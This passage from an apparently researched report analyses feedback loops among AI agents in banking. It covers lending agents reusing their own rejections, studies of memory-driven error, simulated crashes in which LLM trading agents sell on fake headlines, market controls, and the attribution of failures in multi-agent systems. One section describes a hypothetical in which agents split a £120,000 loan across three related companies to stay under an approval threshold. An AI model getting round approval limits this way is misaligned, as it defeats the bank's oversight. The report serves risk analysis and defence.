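| 0.95 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 17.4 | 20 points |
| 1 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | Never |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | More than 100 | Never |

The same one-point error grows to five points in the first row and 20 points in the second. After ten months, a bank would find it hard to tell a loop that will level off at 20 points from one that will never level off, because the figures are only two points apart. In practice, the excess has to stop growing once the agent rejects everyone.

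The value of *g* also determines how quickly the excess shrinks once the original mistake is fixed. If the bank teaches the agent about seasonal income, *d* falls to zero. With *g* at 0.8, the remaining excess halves in about three months, but with *g* at 0.95 this takes more than a year. With *g* at 1, the excess never shrinks, because past decisions lead to the same excess each month. In the fraud example, *g* is 1 because every blocked payment counts in full towards the next month's total. The missed frauds correspond to *d*.

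In a real system, *g* depends on how often the agent looks up earlier cases and how much weight it gives them relative to the applicant's own documents. If it finds relevant notes for 90% of food van applications, and each extra percentage point of rejections among those notes raises the chance of rejection by half a percentage point, *g* is 0.45. Keeping only rejections in memory, perhaps because the bank has to justify them if someone complains, would raise *g*. Recording whether borrowers repaid, letting notes expire, or independently checking a sample of decisions would lower it.

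The value of *g* need not be constant either. Suppose the agent retrieves five of last month's notes at random and follows the majority decision. If 55% of last month's decisions were rejections, the agent will reject about 59% this month, then 67%, 80% and 94% in the following months. Starting from 45%, it would drift towards approving everyone. Real agents are unlikely to follow precedents this mechanically, but the example shows that a loop can be nearly harmless at some rejection rates and run away at others.

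### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out a general theory of such loops for models retrained on new data. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their first example is a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

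Let *θ* stand for a model's weights and *D*(*θ*) for the data that result when the bank makes decisions with those weights. Each retraining picks the weights that would have worked best on the data produced under the previous ones:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises the average loss on *D*(*θ*ₜ)

The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model.

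Whether retraining leads to a stable model depends on three quantities. The first, *ε*, limits how far the data can move when the weights change. *β* limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and *γ* is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most

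*εβ*/*γ*

If this ratio is below 1, retraining converges on a single stable model from any starting point. The ratio plays the same role as *g*. If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may not converge. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts 0.5 or more and always 1 when it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Another of their examples is a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on a known feature, with strength *μ*, and partly on the prediction itself, with strength *ε*. Retraining then follows *θ*ₜ₊₁ = *εθ*ₜ + *μ*, which is the simple model's equation for excess rejections with *ε* in place of *g* and *μ* in place of *d*. *θ* settles at *μ*/(1 − *ε*).

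A stable model is not necessarily a good one. In the coin example, the model with the smallest errors, after accounting for its own influence, has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*). When *μ* and *ε* are both 0.2, retraining stops at 0.25, although 0.33 would be better. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model and the best one must be close together under certain conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), a later paper on the same theory, gives cases in which the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the best one, and one in which retraining converges on the worst model available.

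A bank could also have more than one stable model. Suppose food vans default 3% of the time on loans at 6% interest and 8% of the time at 12%. If the bank predicts 3% and charges 6%, it turns out to be right. If it predicts 8% and charges 12%, it also turns out to be right. Comparing predictions with actual defaults, the standard test of a credit model, would not reveal that the second bank is causing many of the defaults it predicts. (Here a five-point change in the prediction moves defaults by five points, so *g* is 1 over that range and the guarantee of a single stable model no longer applies.)

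The theorem covers models that minimise a well-behaved loss. A language model that reads its old notes is not minimising such a loss, so a bank cannot calculate *εβ*/*γ* for its lending agent. The theory also assumes that the model is retrained on the outcomes its decisions produce, but a lender does not see whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Looking only where something turned up before

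Ensign and colleagues study data that exist only where someone has looked. In their simplest model, a police officer visits one of two areas each day. An urn holds red balls for the first area and black balls for the second, and the colour of a ball drawn at random determines where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added to the urn.

If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to the first area and 11% of visits to the second, the officer eventually goes only to the second. If the two rates are equal, the visits settle at a random split that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, and further visits never correct the split to reflect that the areas are alike. The same would happen to an agent that sent a bank's investigators to restaurants or garages according to how many frauds they had found in each.

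The system goes wrong because it counts discoveries without adjusting for the number of visits. If two areas have the same amount of crime but one gets 90% of the visits, that area will supply about 90% of the discoveries. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding 90% of the discoveries from that area and 10% of those from the other. In their simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, every patrol went to one of two areas under the uncorrected urn model, although the crime rates justified sending only 56.7% there. The corrected model came close to that share.

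Reports from residents also help, because they do not depend on where the officer goes. If these reports and the officer's discoveries count equally, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the 10% area 46.4% of the visits, against a correct share of 47.6%. The error grows as the areas become more different or as discoveries count for more. A bank can use complaints from fraud victims in the same way. Lending has no real equivalent, because a rejected food van owner has no repayment to report. Reweighting also fails once the agent rejects a whole group, because there are no outcomes left to reweight.

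### Experiments on agents that reuse their own records

Experiments with language model agents have mostly used games, driving or computer tasks, where researchers know the right answer. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that look up similar past cases before acting. One answers questions about health records, another plans a car's path and the third classifies attacks on a network. All three started with 100 or 180 stored examples and then worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks, mostly using GPT-4o mini. The researchers varied what the agents could add to memory:

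| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% correct | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases that agreed with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. Agents copied a stored answer more closely when the stored case was more similar to the new one. To test whether errors were building up, Xiong and colleagues ran the driving agent with the correct path in place of each stored answer. The agent that stored everything fell further and further behind this error-free version.

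These agents were often wrong to begin with, so most of what the health records agent stored was bad. A bank would probably not deploy an agent that was right 17% of the time, and a better agent would store fewer errors. But the best filter, in the last row of the table, compared each case with the right answer, which a bank does not have for an applicant it rejected.

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) studied agents that draw general rules from their experience, as the lending agent would if it noted that food vans are risky. They ran three models through ten rounds of learning on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all simulated in text, and after each round tested them on tasks not used for learning. In all four comparisons where the agent wrote rules for the task at hand, it did better when the rules were then discarded than when they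 were stored. Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 54.7% of household tasks without stored rules and 26.7% with them. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next lost only 3.3 percentage points on the same tasks.

Wang and colleagues suspect a process they call error reproduction, in which a bad rule leads the agent to act badly, the agent records what it did, and it later draws the same bad rule from that record. Deleting the first rule does not remove the record or the second rule, just as deleting the false note about the broker left 100 others in place. To look for this process, the researchers flagged rules whose use was associated with lower success, then checked whether new rules descended from flagged ones were flagged more often. They were in most of the six settings, by as much as 55 percentage points.

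This is suggestive, but agents may simply have used the flagged rules on harder tasks. Wang and colleagues say that their data cannot establish cause or the amplification factor *g*. In a separate test on 30 tasks, giving an agent deliberately wrong rules reduced success only from 23% to 20%, or about one task. Memory was also useful overall. Across the nine combinations of model and task, agents that stored rules succeeded 49.0% of the time on average, about eight percentage points more than agents with no memory.

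A third experiment shows how easily one can blame memory for ordinary variation. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 failures by an agent with memory on tasks it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of the failures to a stored lesson that the agent had followed. Some lessons were wrong, such as one that a task was finished once an object lay beside a lit lamp, even though the record it was based on contradicted this. Others were right, but they did not apply or the agent misused them. The judge found no link to memory in the other 48%. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved.

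Lee and colleagues built the memory once and did not let the agent add to it, so they tested whether agents follow bad lessons but not whether those lessons multiply. Their agents did better when they could check a lesson against the original record. Such a check would help the lending agent with the January mistake, because the bank statements would show the seasonal pattern, but they would not show whether the owners would have repaid.

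### What memory adds to an old problem

In a June 2026 paper, the European Financial Services Round Table (EFR) lists persistent memory as one of six security risks of agents. Its banking case closely resembles the food van example. A fraud or credit agent stores its rejections, compares new cases with them and settles on ever narrower patterns. In the insurance case, an underwriting agent reuses the reasons given for old settlements and becomes less sensitive to new evidence. Neither case requires an attacker, although the paper is about security. EFR warns that the results could include discrimination, penalties and lawsuits. The paper's cases are all illustrations, and EFR acknowledges that the likelihood and impact of agents' risks are still hard to assess.

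Credit models had this problem before banks used AI agents. Ensign and colleagues gave loans as an example in 2017, and Perdomo and colleagues opened their 2020 paper with an example about a bank. A traditional credit score is trained only on loans that the bank made, so the bank may never discover that the score is wrong about food vans. Human underwriters follow precedents too. Selective labels are therefore not a new risk of agentic AI, and a bank that replaced its agent with a credit score would still have them.

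A credit score fitted to repaid and defaulted loans leaves out rejected applicants. But an agent with memory keeps past rejections and uses them as precedents, so they count against the next applicant.

Memory also makes the loop faster. A credit model that the bank retrains every quarter completes ten rounds in two and a half years, but an agent that reads the previous day's notes can complete ten in two working weeks. If *g* were 0.95 and *d* one point per round in both cases, the excess would reach eight points after ten rounds. Both values could well be lower for the agent, since one day adds few notes to a large memory, but the bank would have far less time to notice the excess.

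Letting an agent act automatically removes a source of correction. If an underwriter overrules one in ten of the agent's rejections, the bank makes some loans to food vans, sees whether the owners repay, and has approvals in its memory as well as rejections. The bank gets none of this evidence when the agent rejects applicants by itself. This matters less where underwriters nearly always agree with the agent, and in 2026 most banks' agents still only make recommendations.

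The effect of past decisions is easier to measure in the agent than in a credit score, because the agent's notes are separate from the model. A bank can run the same applications with and without the notes and count how many decisions change. That would show how much the precedents matter, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

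## Feedback loops between institutions and markets

In a market loop, a feedback loop between institutions, the trades of some institutions change the prices or signals to which others respond. A bank can test how much old notes affect its own lending agent, but it has no such test for a market loop because it sees only the price and its own trades, not the decisions that connect them. The price can collapse even when every agent works as its owner intended, without a fault like the one in Knight Capital's router.

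### How one sale leads to another

When someone sells shares faster than others want to buy them, the price falls. Some holders then sell too, perhaps because they have a rule to limit losses or because they suspect the seller knows something they don't. Their sales lower the price further.

Suppose each $1 fall prompts other traders to sell 1,000 shares, and selling 1,000 shares lowers the price by 50 cents. An initial fall of $1 then causes a further fall of 50 cents, then 25 cents, and so on, for a total of $2. In general, if traders sell *s* shares for every dollar the price falls, and each share sold lowers the price by *λ* dollars,

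total fall = initial fall / (1 − *sλ*)

The product *sλ* works like *g* in the food van example. Once it reaches 1, the price keeps falling until the sellers run out of shares or new buyers arrive.

Shared models and shared news make *s* larger. If 100 investors have 1,000 shares each to trade, and 52 sell while 48 buy, the market has to absorb only 4,000 shares. If all 100 use agents built on one language model, and the agents read the same bad headline, they may try to sell 100,000 shares within minutes. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents can start to move together without a common shock if they defer to one another more when markets are under stress.

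The usual precedent is the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. According to Wang and Saxena, the crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion. A large automated sell programme ran in a market whose liquidity (the amount people can trade without moving the price much) was shrinking as prices became more volatile. The crash shows that feedback loops occur in markets, but it does not show that language model agents would make them worse, because the trading programs of 2010 did not use language models.

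### Fifteen designs and seven sets of code

To find out whether such agents could cause or deepen a crash, Wang and Saxena started with the published designs that developers copy. They narrowed 127 candidate papers down to 15 trading agents. Two reviewers scored each design on nine points, four about coping with a market shock and five about resisting manipulation. The results for market shocks were poor:

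| What the design should do in a crash | No credit | Partial credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice warning signs | 10 designs | 5 | 0 |
| React quickly | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Limit losses | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Recover afterwards | 8 | 7 | 0 |

No paper describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. The designs earned full credit on nine of 75 scores for resistance to manipulation, each time because they lacked a feature that someone might attack, such as long-term memory.

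The scores reflect what the papers describe, and a running system may have controls that its paper leaves out. Wang and Saxena say their scoring rules exclude subjective judgement, but when they had a language model score the same papers, its scores differed from the reviewers' on 53% of the points. They take this as evidence that the task needs human experts, but it could also mean the rules are less clear than they think.

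Seven of the 15 designs have published code, which Wang and Saxena audited with the help of Claude Sonnet 5.5. None of the seven enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule to sell once a loss reaches a set size) outside the language model. The code for one design, QuantAgent, contains neither the risk agent nor the stop-loss that its paper describes. Two of the programs run model-written code on the user's computer without isolating it.

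None of the seven can send an order to a market, so in their published form they don't need a stop. The lack of a stop matters once someone connects one of them to a brokerage account and assumes that its "risk manager" is a hard limit, when it is just another prompt.

### Three models and a fake headline

Wang and Saxena then measured how three language models trade. Each model received 108 descriptions of a market in which it held 300 shares, and had to buy, sell or hold. The descriptions varied the recent price change, the stock, and whether the position was new or already 3% down. Half included an unsourced report that the US markets regulator was investigating the company's accounts. The researchers asked about each description three times, and separately tested four hoaxes that had moved real markets:

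| Situation | gpt-5.6-luna sells | deepseek-v4-flash sells | gemini-3.5-flash sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake report of an investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| No news, price down 6%, position at a loss | 0% | 89% | 33% at most |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the hacked AP news account, 2013 | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
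| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold in response to the fake report, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. The two models retested behaved much the same when the story was changed to a chief executive's resignation or a cut in profit forecasts, and when a longer prompt imitated a team with analysts and a cautious risk manager.

The models differed much more when there was no news. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek often sold after large falls if it was already losing money. Gemini sometimes did the same, but when its position was new, it bought after falls in up to 67% of cases, which would help to steady a market.

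Luna's caution over the AP tweet and the Pentagon report looks like good judgement, since nearly all its replies said that the news needed confirmation. Gemini's apparent scepticism about the AP tweet apparently came from memory of the 2013 hack, which would not help it with a new hoax. The tweet's original wording named Barack Obama, and Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, often identifying the hack in its reply. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96%.

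### A market with hundreds of agents

The simulated market of Wang and Saxena has one stock with a true value of $100 and runs for an hour in steps of one second. Each second,

new price = old price + *λ* × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

where *λ* starts at $0.0004 per share and can rise fivefold as the price becomes more volatile. Value traders, who know the true value, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. Each agent holds 300 shares, makes a decision every four minutes, and trades with the frequencies measured for one of the three models.

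A steady stream of sales should push the price down until the value traders buy as fast as others sell:

80 × (dollars below $100) = shares sold per second

A programme that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, and the formula gives a price fall of $2.50. In the simulation the price fell by 2.6%. The 400 agents together also own 120,000 shares, but if they all sell within one four-minute cycle, they sell 500 a second, and the formula gives a fall of $6.25. The simulated fall was larger, about 9.6%, presumably because some of the agents' large orders arrived close together and liquidity shrank as the price moved. Faster selling therefore caused a crash with the same number of shares that the market could absorb over ten minutes.

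Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. They ran each setting 50 times. The fake headline by itself lowered the price by 0.1%, but it had a much larger effect through agents that followed DeepSeek's decisions:

| Number of agents | Runs that crashed after the fake headline |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

The results for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these. Someone who bet against the stock before publishing the headline would profit from the crash without hacking any agent.

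Agents could also cause a crash without an attacker. The sell programme that lowers the price by 2.6% caused a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% with 300. Gemini's agents partly offset their sales by buying when the price fell, and even with 600 of them, only 58% of runs had a crash. Luna's agents never caused a crash because they ignored the price.

In a third experiment, selling from outside the group of agents caused a crash about as large as the one in 2010. The price fell 9.2% without agents, 13.8% with 200 DeepSeek agents, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800. With 400 Gemini agents it fell only 10.8%. The fall with 400 DeepSeek agents increased from 17.3% to 35.9% when they made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes.

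Wang and Saxena based each trading frequency on only nine answers from a model, so they resampled the answers to test how much the results depended on chance. The 17.3% figure varied little, from 15.8% to 18.1%. The results for the sell programme were much less certain, with the crash rate for 800 Gemini agents ranging from 0% to 100%. In a separate check, Luna made live decisions for every agent after the headline, in response to prices that the agents themselves had moved. The market crashed about as often as before.

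### Why a halt helped and a stop-loss did not

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that work outside the language model. A fast halt freezes new orders for ten minutes when the price falls unusually sharply within a minute, by more than three standard deviations of its normal movement. Hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Source checking lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the average deepest falls were:

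| Control | Fake headline | Sell programme | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source checking | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Source checking does not help against the sell programme or the outside crash, because in both cases the agents react to a real fall in price. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for a random half of 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. Checking only the source's name would probably have let through all four real-world hoaxes, since they came from a hacked news account, impostor accounts with verified status, and a press release service.

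Hard limits work well against falling prices but act late against false news, because agents sell on the headline before they have lost anything. Even with hard limits, 6% of the false-news runs crashed.

The hard limits stop an agent from trading but leave it with its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced them with a conventional stop-loss at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. A stop-loss sale protects one investor if few others are selling, but here each sale pushed the price down and took more agents past their own 3% threshold, so they sold too. The stop-loss orders did not wait for the language model, so nothing delayed the next round of sales. They also bypassed the fast halt, so it did not help.

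Halted agents add no further sales, and the value traders can push the price back up. A halt need not trap investors in a loss even when the bad news is true. In a test where the stock's true value dropped 8%, uncontrolled agents drove the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the fast halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

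However, some investors cannot choose to hold. A fund that trades with borrowed money has to sell if its lender demands repayment. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that such selling could amplify market moves in a severe stress. The simulated investors had no debts, so the case for halting is weaker for institutions that have borrowed.

Halts can also interrupt trading when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, the fast halt stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each halt lasted ten minutes, so Gemini's agents could lose up to 24 minutes of the hour. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five reduced the false halts to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini, and still prevented nearly all the damage in a crash. The false halts did not reduce the amount that Gemini's agents traded, as long as the position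 cap was loose enough to let them buy. A false halt could do more harm at a bank, where an agent may have to complete a hedge by a deadline.

US exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays for 15 seconds at a limit set 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. When Wang and Saxena added this rule to their simulation, it did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with the fake headline, because the sales arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. In the outside crash, the rule did pause trading, and with 400 DeepSeek agents it reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%.

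### When agents make prices more accurate

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found that language models can also stabilise a market. They divide each agent's trade into a part that moves the price towards the true value and a remainder:

trade = *b* × (true value − price) + *r*

If the remainders of different agents are unrelated, they cancel out in a large crowd. If they have an average correlation *ρ* and each has variance *σ*², the variance of their average over *N* agents is

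(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

The first term shrinks as agents join the market, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated *σ*² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. By these estimates, however many agents join, they are equivalent to at most about two independent traders.

These figures come from seven models that each responded to 64 trading scenarios. The remainders were more alike for pairs of models that scored higher on general ability tests. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, which suggests that buying from several suppliers may not help much.

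The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Seven models make 21 pairs, but the pairs are not independent observations because each model appears in six of them. The remainder also includes each model's response to trends, volatility and analysts' opinions, so it is not the same as error. Capable models may agree on these responses because they are sensible.

Ross and colleagues then put agents into a simulated market alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The stock's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Each market used one of three models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The main measure was tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

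Tracking error fell steadily as agents replaced noise traders. In markets with only agents, it was $1.33 with Gemini, $1.69 with Haiku and $2.10 with Sonnet. Gemini had the smallest error because it traded most aggressively when the price was wrong. Sonnet scored highest of the three on general ability but traded most cautiously, so its error was the largest.

In another experiment, every agent received eight comments each round. When the comments were generic and mixed, the agents still made prices more accurate, and every order they placed was in the right direction. When all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the stock's value was 25% to 30% too high, tracking error in an all-agent market was five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. Only 54% of Haiku's orders and 42% of Sonnet's were then in the right direction.

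This supports the claim that shared misinformation can turn useful agents into harmful ones, but not quite the claim in the title. Ross and colleagues compared only three models in the market, and ran each setting with misinformation three times. Sonnet did worst on direction, but misinformation raised its volatility less than it raised the other two models' volatility. Testing whether better models make markets riskier would require many more models, ranked by ability, in the same market.

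The two studies disagree less than their results suggest, because their agents had different information. Ross and colleagues gave every agent an estimate of the stock's true value, so an agent could tell when the stock was underpriced. Wang and Saxena's agents saw only prices, their own position and perhaps a headline, so they had no such reason to buy after the price fell. In both studies, agents that believed the same false information traded in the wrong direction together.

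Mixing suppliers helps only when their models behave differently. After the headline, 200 agents using a mixture of the three models tested by Wang and Saxena crashed the market as often as 200 DeepSeek agents did, because all three models usually sold on bad news. In the outside crash, the same mixture reduced the fall with 400 agents from 17.3% to 12.8%, because Luna did not sell in response to price. Giving DeepSeek's agents five different investor personalities, including a patient saver and a bargain hunter, cut the crash rate with 200 agents from 92% to 4%, but 400 agents still crashed the market every time.

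### From simulated agents to real banks

The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the assumed depth of the market. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes moves the price by 2.6%, roughly as in a thinly traded stock. When they made the market two, five and ten times deeper, the number of agents needed rose in proportion, at 200 to 300 for each multiple of the original depth. If the same ratio held in a market 100 times deeper, which they did not test, a crash would take 20,000 to 30,000 agents that all held the same stock and reacted the same way. The American retail broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, but their owners presumably hold many different stocks.

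Timing matters almost as much. The simulated agents all made decisions every four minutes. When Wang and Saxena instead gave each agent its own interval, between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents but 97% of runs with 600. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders, as professional traders usually do, eliminated crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

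The value traders are also simplified, which could bias the results either way. They always know the true value, never run out of money and never panic. With half as many of them, the outside crash with 400 DeepSeek agents reached 31.6%. Real buyers may withdraw in a panic, as some did in 2010, but others may rush in when they recognise that agents are selling for no good reason. The simulation also has only one stock, so it leaves out traders who profit from correcting gaps between related prices, which could soften a crash, and investors who sell one asset to cover losses on another, which could spread it.

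The agents in the 15 research designs resemble a private investor's software more than a bank's. Most British firms in the 2026 survey used agents to support decisions that people made and carried out. Requiring a person to approve each sale slows the loop, and different people are unlikely to approve at the same moment. Banks' trading systems also have to meet rules that the research designs ignore. Wang and Saxena note that American brokers with market access must block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and that EU rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

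These limits make it unlikely that a few hundred agents could crash a large bank's main markets today. The finding about design carries over best because it does not depend on the exact number of agents. A rule that makes each agent sell after a loss can be safe for one institution but dangerous if many adopt it, and a bank that tested its agent alone would see only the benefit.

Agents that banks do not run could also harm them. According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that customers' own agents could speed up a bank run. Suppose thousands of agents watch for signs that a bank is in trouble and move their owners' deposits when they see one. The first withdrawals would be such a sign and would prompt more withdrawals. This is a market feedback loop with deposits in place of shares, and a bank could not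 stop it by improving its own agents.

### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England became more concerned about agents during 2026. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of its Financial Policy Committee told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He named herding, in which traders copy one another or react alike, as a possible future risk.

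In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference of central bankers in Portugal that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they responded similarly to the same triggers. She also said that investors still used AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. She was worried partly about how fast this could change. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that the length of software tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024.

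Breeden also said the Bank was working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations to find which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Computer Weekly reports that they are considering whether markets need safeguards that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a meltdown. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that such a safeguard should not rely only on how far the price is from its recent average.

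By November, Hall's warnings had become more specific. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his view that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity supply. Later that month, the Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of agents, and linked this mainly to cyber and operational risks. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the committee also examined how markets could be affected when agents at different institutions respond to similar information. The Bank is therefore warning about what could happen as agents spread, and does not claim that they have already destabilised a market.

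### Whether agents herd more than people

Several results suggest that language models tend to give similar answers. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Under Ross and colleagues' formula, that implies an average correlation of about 0.68. Wang and Saxena also cite work finding that trading agents adopt herding behavior and amplify it.

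People herd too, as they did over Emulex. In 2013, a tweet from AP's hacked account briefly wiped out $136 billion of market value. The model Luna almost always held its shares when shown that tweet, so a market of similarly cautious agents might have reacted less than the real one did. However, Luna sold everything when shown the Emulex press release.

Neither simulation can show whether agents herd more than people, because neither has realistic human traders. Wang and Saxena added agents to a market of value traders who always know the right price, so the agents could hardly improve the market but could easily make it worse. Ross and colleagues used agents to replace traders who acted at random, so agents with a good estimate of the stock's value were almost bound to help. Real people fall between these extremes, since they know something about value but also panic. To test which herd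 more, researchers would have to give people and agents the same positions, headlines and time to decide, and compare how many sell at once.

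## Whether these failures are harder to detect than in a single model

People who advise banks often claim that failures are harder to detect in an agentic banking system than in a single-model deployment such as a credit score. The two views cited here are professional judgements rather than measurements. Goss and colleagues warn that interacting agents can spread errors across systems before supervisors spot them. According to the Hindustan Times, Naresh Raheja, a former OCC official, makes the related point that agents can behave after deployment in ways that nobody identified during testing.

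There are five main arguments that these failures are harder to detect than those in a single model. Each of an agent's steps can look acceptable while the sequence is wrong. The cause of a failure can be in a different component from the symptom and occur much earlier. Outcomes often arrive late, or the system's own decisions alter them. A model that checks the agent can have the same fault. And tests of one agent do not show how a large group of agents will behave together.

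A bank has to notice that something is wrong and then find the cause. Most of the research is about finding the cause, and starts from runs already known to have failed. A direct test of whether failures are harder to detect in agents would be to plant the same faults in a credit-scoring model and in an agent that does the same job, give both monitoring teams the same budget, and compare how long each team took to notice them. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind, so the evidence is indirect.

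### When every step looks acceptable

Goss and colleagues suggest that a group of agents could learn to work around approval thresholds without being told to evade controls, while still complying with policy at each step. For example, a builder might ask a bank for £120,000. A customer-service agent whose goal is quick approvals has notes showing that the lending agent decides alone on loans of up to £50,000. It helps the builder apply for three loans of £40,000 through three related companies, and the lending agent approves them all. A reviewer who looked at only one of the applications would find nothing wrong.

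Banks knew about this problem long before they used agents. Criminals split cash deposits to stay below reporting limits, and lenders add up the debts of connected borrowers. A rule that totals the lending to each owner would catch the builder. But someone has to think of the rule in advance, and unlike a credit-scoring model, which takes only one step, an agent with many tools can combine steps in ways nobody has listed.

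A faulty sequence of steps can also go unnoticed when the final decision is correct. If the lending agent skips its income check and approves a bakery that can easily afford the loan, the bakery repays and the bank records a success. Mishra and colleagues therefore want tests of agents to cover the steps as well as the final answer.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, provide some evidence on how much the sequence of steps matters. They compared two ways of finding the step where each of 163 failed runs went wrong. A simple classifier saw the words of one step at a time, while the language model GPT-4.1 saw everything up to that point. When researchers had planted the error, the classifier found the right step in 65.7% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 48.1%. When the agents had failed by themselves, the classifier found it in only 20.0% and GPT-4.1 in 54.5%. Planted errors apparently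 tend to be much easier than natural ones to detect from the wording of a single step.

This supports the argument about sequences only weakly. Only 55 of the failures were natural, they came mostly from different kinds of task, and GPT-4.1 is far better at interpreting text than the classifier. On a larger set of 468 failures, a classifier that saw only each step's position, length, format and speaker found 63.1% of the natural errors. Part of the ability to find errors therefore comes from learning where they usually occur.

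### Finding the step that caused a failure

The standard study of the distance between cause and symptom is by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents that answered research questions, and called the collection Who&When. The aim was to find the decisive error in each run. If *Z* is 1 when a run fails and 0 when it succeeds, the decisive error is at

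*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which *Z* = 1 in the original run, but *Z* = 0 after correcting step *t*

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, or roughly 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then tested several ways of having language models do the same job. Showing the model the whole log at once worked best for naming the responsible agent, and was right 53.5% of the time. Going through the log step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the exact step was close to 0%.

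Results on these 184 runs have improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then traces errors along those links. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked an entry in it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result through the handoffs between agents.

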